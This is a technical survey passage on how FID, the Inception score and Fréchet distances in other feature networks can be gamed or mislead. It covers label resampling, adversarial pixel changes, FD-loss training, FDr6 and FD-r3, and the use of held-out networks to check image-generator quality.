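The two scores disagreed about the SigLIP-trained generator, which gave a reason to look at its images. But both scores can improve while the images get worse. Yang and colleagues deliberately produced such a case by taking a generator that makes an image in a single step and training it further on Inception-based scores. They set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, to 100 times their usual value.

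| | Inception score | FID | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator before the extra training | 254.6 | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Generator after it | 660 | 2.09 | 50.66 |
| Real validation photographs | 232.2 | 1.68 | 1.00 |

The resulting images had unnatural colours and clear artefacts. FDr6 divides a generator's Fréchet distance by that of real photographs for each of six feature networks, then averages the six ratios, so higher is worse. The ratio for Inception-v3, one of the six, fell from 1.98 to 1.24, while the average for the other five rose from about 16 to about 61.

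An Inception score so far above that of real photographs is a warning sign. The FID shows no sign of a problem, because it is slightly better than the 2.12 that Yang and colleagues measured for SiT-XL/2, an established generator with an FDr6 of 8.44.

This was a stress test, far from normal training. But Yang and colleagues also report repeatedly seeing similar results in early experiments, with FIDs of 0.9 to 2.1 and Inception scores of 500 to 900 despite poor images. They do not say how many runs produced such results.

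Milder versions appear at ordinary learning rates. Yang and colleagues trained three sizes of JiT, a generator that normally needs 50 steps, to make images in one step by matching Inception features. FID improved to between 0.72 and 0.76 for all three, and the Inception score rose or hardly changed. FDr6 got worse each time, rising from 15.65 to 22.48 for the smallest. Cutting the steps from 50 to one may explain part of that increase, but it cannot explain the changes within a single training run of the smallest JiT. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, followed that run from 50,000 to 75,000 training steps. The Inception distance fell by 29.4%, while the distance in CLIP features, which the training did not use, rose by 8.5%.

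### One network, two neighbouring layers

FID uses the 2,048 Inception features $f(x)$ of an image $x$, and the Inception score uses class probabilities that the final layer computes from them:

$$p(y\mid x)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(Wf(x)+b\big),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the fixed weights of the final layer. Two images with the same features therefore get the same class probabilities. If a flaw leaves the features unchanged, neither score registers it.

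The final layer turns 2,048 features into 1,000 sums, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any class probability. FID can detect such changes, but the Inception score cannot.

This extra information seems to matter little in practice. For *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues saved many versions of a generator during training and computed two Fréchet distances for each, one from the features and one from the 1,000 sums. The two distances were almost perfectly correlated, though the researchers caution that this might not hold for other designs.

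A generator can have an Inception score of 660 and an FID near that of photographs because FID compares only the mean and covariance of the features. Matching these also matches the mean and covariance of the 1,000 sums, which are linear in the features. The distribution of the sums can still differ in shape, and the classifier's confidence depends on that shape. In the earlier example with two overlapping classes, the generator that produced only −1.73 and +1.73 had a Fréchet distance of 0 but a higher Inception-type score than the real data.

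When both scores improve, the second adds little evidence because their errors are correlated. In the example of the 1,000 candidate generators, a high correlation between the errors hid most of the error that selection had introduced.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that these features capture what people see. Pooling averages each feature over the 8 by 8 grid, which discards its position in the image. Feature spaces known to match human judgements of similarity keep the positions and contain about six million numbers per image. Studies have also found that ImageNet classifiers rely more on texture than on shape.

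Action-recognition networks have a similar weakness when used to evaluate video. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) describes how the usual Fréchet distance for video can be low even for a clip that flickers, if its individual frames look realistic.

### Which parts of a picture affect FID

FID is calculated for a set of images, so there is no obvious way to tell which part of a single image affects it. To find out, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues added one generated image to a set of 49,999 others. They calculated how strongly the FID of the whole set depended on the features at each position of the new image, and drew the result over the image as a heatmap.

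The researchers made heatmaps of the image regions that most affected FID for StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, trained on FFHQ, a collection of portraits from Flickr. These regions were typically outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so Inception-v3 labels portraits by whatever else is in them, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard. The heatmaps were brightest where the object named by the top label would be, although the researchers had not used the labels to compute them. Averaged over 50,000 portraits, FID was also most sensitive to areas outside the face.

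The result was better for cats because ImageNet includes several kinds of cat. The bright regions were mostly on the animal, though some background objects, such as washbasins, also counted.

To check the heatmaps, the researchers added random noise to half of each image's pixels. FID rose more when they added it to the half that the heatmap marked as important. A portrait generator can therefore get a good FID despite badly formed faces if it renders seat belts accurately.

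### Lowering FID without changing a picture

Suppose one feature has the value 3 in portraits with a seat belt and 0 in all others. Seat belts appear in 10% of the real portraits and 4% of the generated ones. The feature's mean is then 0.30 in the real set and 0.12 in the generated set, and its standard deviations are 0.90 and 0.59, so it adds about 0.13 to the Fréchet distance. Discarding five in eight of the generated portraits without seat belts raises the share with seat belts to 10% and reduces this feature's contribution to 0, without changing any of the remaining portraits.

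Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tried this with real generators. First they drew images from StyleGAN2 and discarded some, until the top ImageNet labels occurred as often as in the real set. This lowered FID by 8% to 11% on five datasets. Next they generated 250,000 candidates and gave each one a probability of being drawn, which they adjusted to make FID as low as possible. (For dogs, where real photographs were scarce, there were 25,000 candidates.) Neither the generator nor any image changed. They then computed Fréchet distances for the resampled sets in three other networks:

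| Images | FID, random draw | FID, top labels matched | FID, fully resampled | ResNet-50 | SwAV | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 4.70 | 1.78 (−66%) | −37% | −13% | −4% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 7.37 | 3.05 (−63%) | −42% | −9% | −11% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 5.17 | 2.11 (−63%) | −33% | −10% | −5% |
| Places | 12.96 | 11.76 | 3.59 (−72%) | −38% | −17% | −11% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 9.39 | 5.92 (−42%) | −17% | −6% | −5% |

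The last three columns give the change after full resampling. Roughly half of the improvement remained when measured with ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier. Much less remained when measured with CLIP or with SwAV, a network trained on images without labels.

The researchers call the changes that move FID without visibly changing the results its *perceptual null space*. They conclude that this space is large, since a 60% improvement in FID would normally count as a major breakthrough and should be easy to see, yet the resampled sets did not look clearly better. Clear artefacts were about as common among the tenth of images with the highest probabilities as among the tenth with the lowest.

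Some of the gain may have been real. If the goal includes matching the variety of real images, a set of portraits with the right share of seat belts is slightly better than one with too few. The falls of 4% to 17% in the distances measured with SwAV and CLIP features may reflect this, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues allow for a minor improvement. The CLIP distance may also be less sensitive, although it differed by about 40% in a separate comparison where the images visibly differed in quality.

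The null space comes from the features rather than from the formula for FID. After the same resampling, the Kernel Inception Distance fell by 87% to 96%, and a version with a kernel sensitive to every moment of the distribution fell by about as much. A better formula can detect Chen's noise images, which matched only means and covariances, but it cannot remove the null space.

A few labels account for most of the effect. When the researchers matched only which classes ranked among the top few for each image, FID on faces dropped steeply, almost to the level reached with full resampling. Matching classes from the middle of the ranking had much less effect.

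In *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (2023), Veeramacheneni, Wolter and colleagues repeated the full resampling on faces. FID fell by 52.5%, but the Fréchet distance in DINOv2 features fell by only 1.5%, and their own metric, FWD, got worse by 17.8%. FWD applies the Fréchet formula to wavelet coefficients, which describe an image's detail at different scales and positions, so it doesn't depend on a trained network.

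### Generators with ImageNet-trained parts

Nobody would publish a resampled set as a better generator, but the same effect can arise by accident if a generator is trained using a network that already responds to ImageNet's classes.

*Projected GANs Converge Faster* (Sauer, Chitta and colleagues, 2021) introduced a design of this kind. A Projected GAN's discriminator receives features from a fixed, pretrained image classifier instead of pixels. The design reached record FIDs on 22 datasets and matched earlier records up to 40 times faster, which cut training from five days to under three hours.

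The record FIDs on faces were misleading. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues report that Sauer and colleagues' own survey of human preferences found that Projected FastGAN, one version of the design, tended to produce worse and less varied portraits than StyleGAN2. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared the two at roughly equal FID and recall, Projected FastGAN distorted many more faces and had a significantly higher CLIP distance. They think that the discriminator passes its sensitivity to ImageNet classes on to the generator, which then reproduces seat belts and bow ties more faithfully than it otherwise would.

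Veeramacheneni and colleagues extended the comparison to four datasets. On three of them, they compared Projected FastGAN with DDGAN, a hybrid of a diffusion model and a GAN. Each pair below lists Projected FastGAN first.

| Images | Rival | Inception score | FID | DINOv2 distance | FWD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | DDGAN | 2.93 / 2.67 | 6.4 / 7.6 | 686 / 200 | 1.39 / 0.41 |
| Flickr faces | StyleGAN2 | 5.36 / 5.31 | 4.1 / 4.3 | 593 / 420 | 0.65 / 0.31 |
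| Crops in a field | DDGAN | 2.46 / 2.33 | 4.7 / 26.2 | 172 / 233 | 1.44 / 1.36 |
| Satellite images | DDGAN | 3.85 / 3.65 | 9.0 / 23.6 | 425 / 405 | 0.76 / 0.12 |

The Inception score and FID both rank Projected FastGAN first on all four datasets, but they use the same network, so their agreement is not strong support for that ranking. FWD ranks it second on all four datasets, and the DINOv2 distance ranks it second on three.

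The evidence is strongest for the celebrity faces. Volunteers mistook DDGAN's faces for real ones 32.5% of the time and Projected FastGAN's 20.0%. But Projected FastGAN's images matched the real photographs better than DDGAN's in how often each ImageNet label came up, as the explanation predicts. When Veeramacheneni and colleagues retrained Inception-v3 to recognise facial attributes and recomputed FID, DDGAN scored 3.1 and Projected FastGAN 5.6, reversing the original ranking. Only the network's training had changed, so the original ranking must have depended on what the network had learned from ImageNet.

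The case against FID is weak for the crop images. The volunteers mistook 57% of DDGAN's images and 50% of Projected FastGAN's for real ones. The study collected over 1,000 responses across four sets of generated images, and if each set got about 250, a gap of seven points could easily be chance. The two models' FWD scores differ by only 6%. The DINOv2 distance and an Inception-v3 retrained on the crop images both agree with FID. Veeramacheneni and colleagues attribute the retrained network's result to the small dataset of 3,600 photographs, but it is also possible that Projected FastGAN produces better pictures of wheat.

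Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that an ImageNet classifier can also cause similar interference outside the discriminator, when it selects the training data or takes part in sampling. Their example of data selection is the GAN from *Instance Selection for GANs*, which trained on only the more typical photographs.

### Pixel changes that move the scores against appearance

Accidental gains of this kind are modest compared with what a deliberate attack achieves. Barratt and Sharma had already shown that noise can get a nearly perfect Inception score. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, attacked both scores in both directions, with these results on ImageNet:

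| Images | Inception score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged photographs | 250.7 | 0 |
| Photographs altered by at most 1% of the pixel range | 2.9 | 7,929 |
| Noise, optimised separately for each score | 136.8 | 1.05 |

The altered photographs look the same as the originals to a person, but their FID is about 27 times as high as JiT's when JiT is run in one step without retraining. JiT's FID is then 292, and it produces no sensible images. The unchanged photographs have an FID of 0 because Alfarra and colleagues compared them with themselves.

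Chen matched only the mean and covariance of a whole set's features. Alfarra and colleagues made the noise with an FID of 1.05 by matching each noise image to the features of one photograph. The full distribution of features therefore nearly matches too, as do the class probabilities computed from those features. Any score based on Inception-v3's features or outputs, including the Inception score, KID and the standard version of MIND, should rate this noise about as highly as real photographs.

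Alfarra and colleagues also report that truncation raised StyleGAN2's FID from 2.65 to 21.81, although the truncated faces looked better and had fewer artefacts. They count this as an error in FID, but it is weaker evidence than the pixel changes because truncation also makes the faces more alike, which should worsen a score meant to measure variety.

### FID with a robust network

If the weakness lies in the network, a more robust network might remove it. Alfarra and colleagues trained Inception-v3 adversarially on ImageNet, as Santurkar and colleagues had done with ResNet-50, and used its features to compute a Fréchet distance they call R-FID.

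R-FID was much harder to disturb. In the more robust of its two versions, altering photographs by at most 1% of the pixel range gave a score of only 4.5, compared with 16.7 for mild random noise and 198 for heavy noise. The attacks that raised R-FID also added patterns that people can recognise, much as Santurkar and colleagues had found when they followed a robust classifier's gradients.

The protection is limited. When the permitted change was 3% of the pixel range, R-FID reached 265, which is worse than its score for photographs with heavy noise. The main pixel tests also covered only attacks that make good images score badly, whereas training a generator on the score can make bad images score well.

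R-FID may not be a good measure of quality, either. StyleGAN2's faces had an R-FID of 113.8, against an ordinary FID of 2.65. Alfarra and colleagues see this as a sign that R-FID is better at telling generated faces from real ones. But R-FID only ranged from 113.7 to 119.9 across three truncation settings whose faces clearly differed in realism and variety.

Adversarial training also does not protect against class resampling, which changes no pixels. The robust network was still trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the ResNet-50 results show that another classifier trained on the same classes can share much of the null space.

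### Where the scores have tracked progress

The Inception score and FID have still been useful guides over ordinary ranges of quality. JiT fails when it runs in one step without retraining, and both scores reflect this, with an Inception score of 2.0 and an FID of 292. Dufour and colleagues show the same scenes from versions of one model with FIDs from 43 down to 3.6, and the pictures visibly improve as the FID falls.

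FID also does well on ImageNet, whose images suit its features. Veeramacheneni and colleagues ranked four generators of 64-pixel ImageNet images, with FIDs from 33.5 down to 3.1. FWD, which doesn't depend on ImageNet's classes, gave the same order as FID.

Despite their criticism, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues consider FID very reliable for tracking a training run and detecting failures. When adjusting a model's settings improves FID, they say, the images generally seem to get better too. Their practical advice draws on conversations with people who had trained over 10,000 generative models, which is broad experience but not a controlled test. They consider FID less reliable for comparing two quite different designs or training methods, because one may happen to reproduce the irrelevant classes better.

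FID can also fall while individual pictures get worse, even when nobody has exploited the network. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* calls this sign reversal. Stronger guidance, for instance, can improve how well each picture matches its text prompt and still raise FID. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) compared six datasets and found that the problem depends on how widely the real images are spread. On widely spread datasets, FID followed recall more closely than precision, and recall can improve while individual pictures get worse. Switching to DINOv2 features or a kernel distance did not remove this dependence. The fault comes from combining realism and variety in one number rather than from a shared blind spot, so a second feature network may not reveal it.

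### When a lower FID is evidence of learned features

The first thing to check is whether an ImageNet classifier supplied part of the discriminator, selected the training photographs, guided the sampling or provided the training objective. If it did any of these, FID is no longer independent of the training, and another ImageNet classifier is a poor way to check the result. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend confirming an improvement in FID with a Fréchet distance computed from a network that was not trained on ImageNet classification, such as CLIP or SwAV.

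An improvement in FID should also remain after class matching, which means sampling each generator's images so that their top ImageNet labels occur as often as in the real set. Suppose generator A has an FID of 5.0 and B has 4.5, and matching brings them to 4.5 and 4.4. Most of B's advantage then came from label proportions. This test is most useful for faces, cars and other images that fit ImageNet's classes badly. It adds little for ImageNet generators that produce 50 images per class, because their labels are already close to balanced. The test is also lenient, because matching only the top label removes a small part of what full resampling can remove.

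A gain in FID has to be larger than retraining would produce by chance. For single runs of the models that Dufour and colleagues studied, that means a gap of about 3.6%. Both FIDs must also be computed with the same copy of Inception-v3. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues got 5.30 for one generator with the TensorFlow weights and 3.69 with the PyTorch weights, a far larger difference than most published improvements.

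Gaps that fall between these thresholds are easy to misread. A 6% gap in FID between two designs is too large to be seed noise, but matching the top labels alone moved FID by 8% to 11%. Without the label-matching test, a 6% gap is weak evidence of which design makes better pictures.

A gain that fails an independent check can still be partly real. When Yang and colleagues trained their one-step generator on Inception features at the normal learning rate, its FID fell from 3.31 to 0.81 and its images looked better. Its distance in CLIP features fell by only 10%, compared with 76% for FID. They add that the images were not necessarily better than those of other generators with FIDs of 1.0 to 1.5.

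## Fréchet distance in other feature networks as the held-out measure

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend checking a good FID with the Fréchet distance in another feature network. This check became more important in April 2026, when Yang and colleagues showed how to train a generator directly on the Fréchet distance. When a generator has been trained to lower its FID, only other measures can show whether its images have improved.

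### Turning the distance into a training loss

Every term in the Fréchet formula is differentiable, so training on FID was always possible in principle. But FID needs tens of thousands of images, and a training step can usually compute gradients for only about a thousand. Earlier attempts estimated the distance from a single batch. When Yang and colleagues tried this with batches of 1,024, their generator's FID rose from 3.31 to 3.84.

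Their method, FD-loss, estimates the distance from many images but computes gradients for only a few:

1. The generator makes 1,024 images, and a feature network with fixed weights turns them into features.
2. These features join a queue that holds the features of the last 50,000 or so images, and the oldest ones drop out.
3. The program computes the mean and covariance of the whole queue, then the Fréchet distance to the mean and covariance of the real training images.
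4. It calculates gradients through the newest 1,024 images only, treats the older features as constants, and adjusts the generator's weights.

The program uses the real photographs only once, to compute their mean and covariance in advance. With a queue of 50,000, FID fell to 0.89. A second version, which replaces the queue with running averages that give each new batch a weight of 0.1%, reached an FID of 0.81.

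Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation*, describe what this gradient does to each image. With a single feature, it pushes an image whose feature value is $z$ towards

$$z'=m_r+\frac{s_r}{s_g}\,(z-m_g),$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) images. Suppose the real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated ones a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. An image at 3 then moves towards 1, while an image at −1 stays where it is. No image has a particular photograph as its target. Once the two means and the two standard deviations match, $z'=z$ and the pushing stops, whatever the images look like.

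### The better-than-real paradox

FD-loss lowered the FID of the largest generators to 0.72, below the 1.68 that real validation photographs get. Yet the generated images are still easy to tell from real ones, and people chose the photographs more often in Yang and colleagues' own preference study.

A generator can score below 1.68 without producing images more realistic than photographs, because 1.68 is not the lowest score that realistic images can get. It is the distance between the mean and covariance of one set of 50,000 photographs and those of the training set, and part of it is sampling bias. A generator trained to match exactly those two statistics can come closer to them than the 50,000 photographs do.

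Yang and colleagues responded with FDr6, which averages ratios because raw distances are not comparable between networks. The ratio for one network (FDr) and the average of all six are

$$\mathrm{FDr}_i=\frac{\mathrm{FD}_i(\text{generated},\,\text{training})}{\mathrm{FD}_i(\text{validation},\,\text{training})},\qquad \mathrm{FDr6}=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\mathrm{FDr}_i .$$

Validation photographs score exactly 1 in every network, so a ratio of 2 means twice their Fréchet distance. The formula gives a squared distance, so if only the means differ, a ratio of 2 corresponds to a difference 1.41 times as large.

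| Feature network | What it learned from | Distance of validation photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet labels | 1.68 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | Filling in hidden parts of images, then ImageNet labels | 56.87 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 14.19 |
| MAE | Filling in hidden parts of images | 0.04 |
| SigLIP | Images paired with text | 0.60 |
| CLIP | Images paired with text | 5.60 |

*Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (2026) prints the formula with an MAE divisor of 0.04, but Yang and colleagues' published ratios imply an unrounded value of about 0.043. Dividing by the rounded figure would make the MAE ratio about 7% too high.

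### The cross-check matrix

Yang and colleagues trained separate copies of pMF-B, the small one-step generator with an FID of 3.31, on five of the networks and scored every copy in all six. Each row below is a generator, and each of the six network columns gives its FDr in that network. "SIM" stands for SigLIP, Inception and MAE together.

| Trained on | FID | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP | FDr6 |
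|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 3.31 | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | **0.48** | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 0.98 | **0.34** | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.91 | 2.14 | **2.11** | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 3.83 | 1.92 | 5.30 | **1.11** | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
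| SigLIP | 7.71 | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | **3.61** | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SIM | 0.94 | **0.56** | 0.85 | 4.65 | **2.36** | **6.94** | 9.81 | 4.20 |

The bold figures come from networks used in training, so they show how well the optimisation worked. The other figures are held out. CLIP was not used in training for any row, so its column gives a fair comparison of all the rows.

Of the trained copies, the one trained on Inception has the best FID and the worst CLIP ratio, while the one trained on SigLIP has the worst FID. Across the five generators trained on one network each, the CLIP ranking is the exact reverse of the FID ranking. Yang and colleagues' visual comparison supports the CLIP ranking, since they found better object structure in the copies trained on newer networks than in the copy with the lowest FID.

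But FID and the ConvNeXt distance are both held-out measures for the SigLIP-trained copy, and both got worse, which needs explaining as much as the CLIP result does. Exaggerated classes are a plausible explanation, given this copy's very high Inception score. The damage was avoidable, because the generator in the SIM row has both a low FID and the lowest CLIP ratio in the table.

FDr6 can mislead in this comparison. It ranks the SigLIP-trained copy ahead of the MAE-trained one, but 58% of the SigLIP copy's improvement in FDr6 comes from the SigLIP column. The average over the five networks that a copy did not train on falls by 43% for the MAE-trained copy, 38% for SigLIP, 37% for ConvNeXt, 32% for DINOv2 and 20% for Inception.

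The average also gives the networks very unequal influence. For pMF-B before further training, SigLIP and CLIP together account for two thirds of FDr6, while Inception and ConvNeXt account for less than 5%, so the separate columns are more informative than the average.

### When the held-out distances rise

With pMF-B, training on Inception improved every other column at least a little, so part of the gain was real. The JiT generators fared worse, since their FDr6 rose as their FID fell (from 15.65 to 22.48 for the smallest, JiT-B). Yang and colleagues give a breakdown by network for the largest, JiT-H:

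| JiT-H | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 50 steps | 1.18 | 2.52 | 4.28 | 5.65 | 11.91 | 20.40 |
| Trained on Inception, one step | 0.43 | 1.92 | 5.39 | 13.21 | 20.70 | 19.44 |
| Trained on SIM, one step | 0.45 | 0.86 | 2.10 | 0.43 | 1.68 | 10.37 |

After training on Inception alone, the MAE ratio more than doubled and the SigLIP ratio rose by 74%, but the CLIP ratio improved slightly. A laboratory that used CLIP as its only held-out network would have missed the problem. Sampling in one step instead of 50 cannot be the whole cause, because the SIM-trained version also uses one step and improves in all six networks.

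Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Cross-Entropy*, found something similar in autoregressive generators, which build a picture from a sequence of discrete codes. They trained one such generator, LlamaGen, on Inception features for 3,000 steps. FID fell from 5.30 to 3.06 and the Inception score rose from 191 to 241, while FDr6 rose from 16.76 to 16.97. Since FDr6 includes the improved Inception ratio, the other five ratios must have risen by about 3% on average. That rise is too small to interpret from a single run, but those five ratios clearly did not improve as much as FID did.

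Adding MAE and SigLIP to the training lowered FDr6 to 12.30 and raised FID to 4.09, which was still better than at the start. However, the version trained on Inception alone had the highest recall, 0.53 compared with 0.45 for the original. The FID gain may therefore partly reflect a real increase in variety, although recall here also relies on a feature network.

### Fréchet hacking and a network that adapts

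Gao and colleagues use the term *Fréchet hacking* for training in which the optimised Fréchet distance keeps improving while image quality and the distances in other networks stall or get worse. Their main evidence is the JiT-B run in which the CLIP distance worsened while the Inception distance kept improving, and the noise pattern that lowered FID while visibly spoiling the images.

They blame the fixed feature network. Training does not penalise the generator for flaws that the network's features miss, however long it continues. Adding more fixed networks catches more flaws, but those that all the networks miss still go unpenalised.

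Their remedy, AdvFD, keeps the three SIM networks and adds a fourth whose weights change during training. It starts as a copy of Inception-v3. The training alternates between two kinds of step, much as in a GAN:

- The generator's weights change so as to reduce the Fréchet distance in all four networks.
- The fourth network's weights change so as to increase the Fréchet distance between real and generated images in its own features.

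If the generator starts to exploit a flaw that the fourth network's features miss, the second kind of step can change those features until they detect it.

There is a trivial way to increase a Fréchet distance, which is to make all the features larger. Multiplying every feature by 10 multiplies the distance by 100 without revealing any new difference. AdvFD prevents this by whitening, which rescales the features so that the real images always have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and no correlations between features. For one feature the adaptive distance is then

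$$m_g^2+(s_g-1)^2,$$

where $m_g$ and $s_g$ describe the generated images after the same rescaling. Multiplying the original feature by 10 no longer changes the result. Without whitening, training broke down and FID rose to 10.69.

Gao and colleagues start from Inception-v3, although it is the network with the best-documented weaknesses. They argue that the weakness lies in keeping the network fixed, and they tested this on JiT-B. FID was 1.62 with the extra copy of Inception frozen, 0.79 when the copy could adapt, and 1.00 without the copy.

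They also ran ordinary FD-loss for longer, to match AdvFD's computing time. This didn't help, but it is a poor example of hacking because FID, the metric being optimised, got worse, rising to 1.71. The run had probably become unstable.

### FD-r3

Gao and colleagues needed a score that their own training had not touched. FDr6 would not do, because three of its six networks are the SIM networks. They therefore also report FD-r3, the average ratio over the other three:

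$$\text{FD-r3}=\frac{1}{3}\big(\mathrm{FDr}_{\text{ConvNeXt}}+\mathrm{FDr}_{\text{DINOv2}}+\mathrm{FDr}_{\text{CLIP}}\big).$$

For a SIM-trained generator, FDr6 is the midpoint between FD-r3 and the average for the three training networks. JiT-B trained with FD-loss has an FDr6 of 5.53 and an FD-r3 of 8.45, so its average in the training networks is 2.61. For pMF-H, the largest generator in the pMF family, training lowered the average in the SIM networks by 86%, to 1.09, which is close to the score of real photographs, but lowered FD-r3 by 56%, to 2.69.

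| Generator | FDr6, FD-loss | FDr6, AdvFD | FD-r3, FD-loss | FD-r3, AdvFD | Change in FD-r3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 5.53 | 3.92 | 8.45 | 6.03 | −29% |
| JiT-L | 3.24 | 2.01 | 5.46 | 3.20 | −41% |
| JiT-H | 2.65 | 1.80 | 4.44 | 2.93 | −34% |
| pMF-B | 3.50 | 3.32 | 4.49 | 4.22 | −6% |
| pMF-L | 2.09 | 1.89 | 2.72 | 2.57 | −6% |
| pMF-H | 1.89 | 1.74 | 2.69 | 2.50 | −7% |

AdvFD improves FD-r3 for all six generators, but the gain is large only for JiT. The pMF gains are less certain because Gao and colleagues report no repeated training runs and nobody has published the spread of FD-r3 between runs, although all three pMF generators improved.

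FD-r3 may not have been fully held out either. Gao and colleagues compared four weights for the adaptive term and several starting networks on JiT-B, and the settings they adopted for JiT had the best FD-r3 in each comparison. If they chose the settings by FD-r3, the score for JiT-B is slightly too good. The effect is probably small because there were so few candidates, and the larger JiT models show even bigger gains with the same settings and no search of their own.

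The choice between FDr6 and FD-r3 can reverse a ranking. JiT-H trained with FD-loss beats BAR-L, a generator that works with discrete codes, on FDr6 (2.65 against 3.57) but loses to it on FD-r3 (4.44 against 3.35). Gao and colleagues also combined FD-loss with DMD, a method that uses a diffusion model for guidance. On JiT-B, this worsened FDr6 from 5.53 to 5.90 but improved FD-r3 from 8.45 to 6.75.

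Zhang, Lin and colleagues say that FDr6 is not a fully held-out measure when training uses some of its networks. The name FDr5 refers to different averages in different papers. Zhang, Shi and colleagues use it for the average over the five networks left after training on Inception, while in *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* it includes Inception and leaves out ConvNeXt. FDr5 values from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

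Zhang, Shi and colleagues obtained the best FD-r3 in these experiments without minimising the Fréchet distance. Their method describes the features by a mixture of several normal distributions, each with its own mean and covariance, and matches the mixtures component by component. A set with the right overall mean and covariance but the wrong clusters no longer counts as a match. On pMF-H, using the SIM networks, the method reached an FD-r3 of 1.88, against 2.69 for FD-loss, but its FID was 1.09, against 0.77. Someone choosing by FID would therefore have picked the FD-loss generator, which does worse on the three held-out networks combined.

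FD-r3 applies the Fréchet formula, so this gain is still in means and covariances. The improvement carries over to new features, but the clusters in those features may still be wrong.

### Networks with related training

An average that excludes the training networks is independent of the optimisation only if the remaining networks have different weaknesses. Two pairs of networks among the six are obviously related.

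ConvNeXt-v2 is a weak check on a generator trained on Inception-v3, because both networks learned from ImageNet labels. The name of the ConvNeXt-v2 version that Yang and colleagues used ends in "ft_in22k_in1k", which indicates later fine-tuning on those labels, although they list the network as self-supervised. Their results fit this explanation. When they trained pMF-H on Inception alone, the model's ConvNeXt ratio fell from 1.15 to 0.62, which is better than real photographs, while the other four held-out ratios stayed between 3.4 and 10.8. For JiT-H, the ConvNeXt ratio improved under Inception training while the DINOv2, MAE and SigLIP ratios got worse.

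SigLIP, which was used in the optimisation, and CLIP were both trained to match images with text. CLIP also dominates FD-r3. For pMF-H trained on SIM, the three ratios are 0.57 for ConvNeXt, 1.74 for DINOv2 and 5.77 for CLIP, so CLIP contributes 71% of the total. Most of the held-out score therefore comes from the network whose training most resembles SigLIP's.

It is hard to say how much this inflates the results. In the cross-check matrix, training on SigLIP lowered the CLIP ratio by 53%, but training on MAE, which learned without text, lowered it by 43%, so learning from text can explain only a small part of the improvement. The experiment on JiT-L, the middle-sized JiT model, is more concerning. After training on SigLIP alone, its CLIP ratio was 13.68, about half the original 50-step model's 25.82, but its MAE ratio had risen from 8.07 to 27.68, a deterioration that a check with CLIP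 alone would have missed.

The correlation between the two networks' errors matters in the worked example with 1,000 candidates, but none of these experiments measures it directly. Differences in training data, objective and design make a low correlation more likely, but they don't guarantee it. The safest choice is to report the Fréchet distance in each of several held-out networks and check whether any of the distances rises.

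### Generators that learned from DINOv2

A network can stop being an independent check on a generator even if it was never used in a Fréchet loss. REPA, a widely used training method, makes a diffusion model's internal features resemble those that DINOv2 computes for the same image. RAE, the design behind *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, generates images in the feature space of a network like DINOv2. For these generators, the DINOv2 distance is not held out, and neither is FD-r3, which includes it.

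Yang and colleagues scored the same diffusion design, SiT-XL/2, with and without REPA:

| Feature network | SiT-XL/2 | With REPA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 7.89 | 4.27 | −46% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.02 | 1.22 | −40% |
| SigLIP | 16.14 | 9.87 | −39% |
| Inception | 1.26 | 0.85 | −33% |
| MAE | 5.62 | 3.85 | −31% |
| CLIP | 17.69 | 12.65 | −28% |

Fréchet distance falls most in DINOv2, as one would expect because that network guided the training, but it also falls by an average of 34% in the other five networks. Most of the gain therefore appears outside DINOv2. Some of it may come from how the images were sampled, because the REPA version applies guidance during only part of sampling.

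Comparisons between designs are more easily distorted. The six networks split evenly on whether RAE-XL or BAR-L is better, so the DINOv2 result alone is weak evidence on that question. RAE-XL has the lower, and so better, ratio with DINOv2 (2.11 against 3.29), MAE and SigLIP, while BAR-L has the lower ratio with CLIP (5.98 against 7.87), ConvNeXt and Inception.

The version of DINOv2 also affects the score. *GPIC* (2026) compares variants with and without registers, which are extra slots in the network that reduce unusually large feature values. The variants with registers consistently gave lower distances for the small, base and large models. DINOv2 distances are therefore comparable only when they come from the same variant.

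### Rechecking a compression method with SwAV

Researchers used a second feature network as a check before anyone trained on the Fréchet distance at this scale. *Improving Statistical Fidelity for Neural Image Compression with Implicit Local Likelihood Models* (Muckley, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that compresses photographs to very few bits and fills in plausible detail when it restores them. The program matched the leading method, HiFiC, on FID with 30% to 40% fewer bits.

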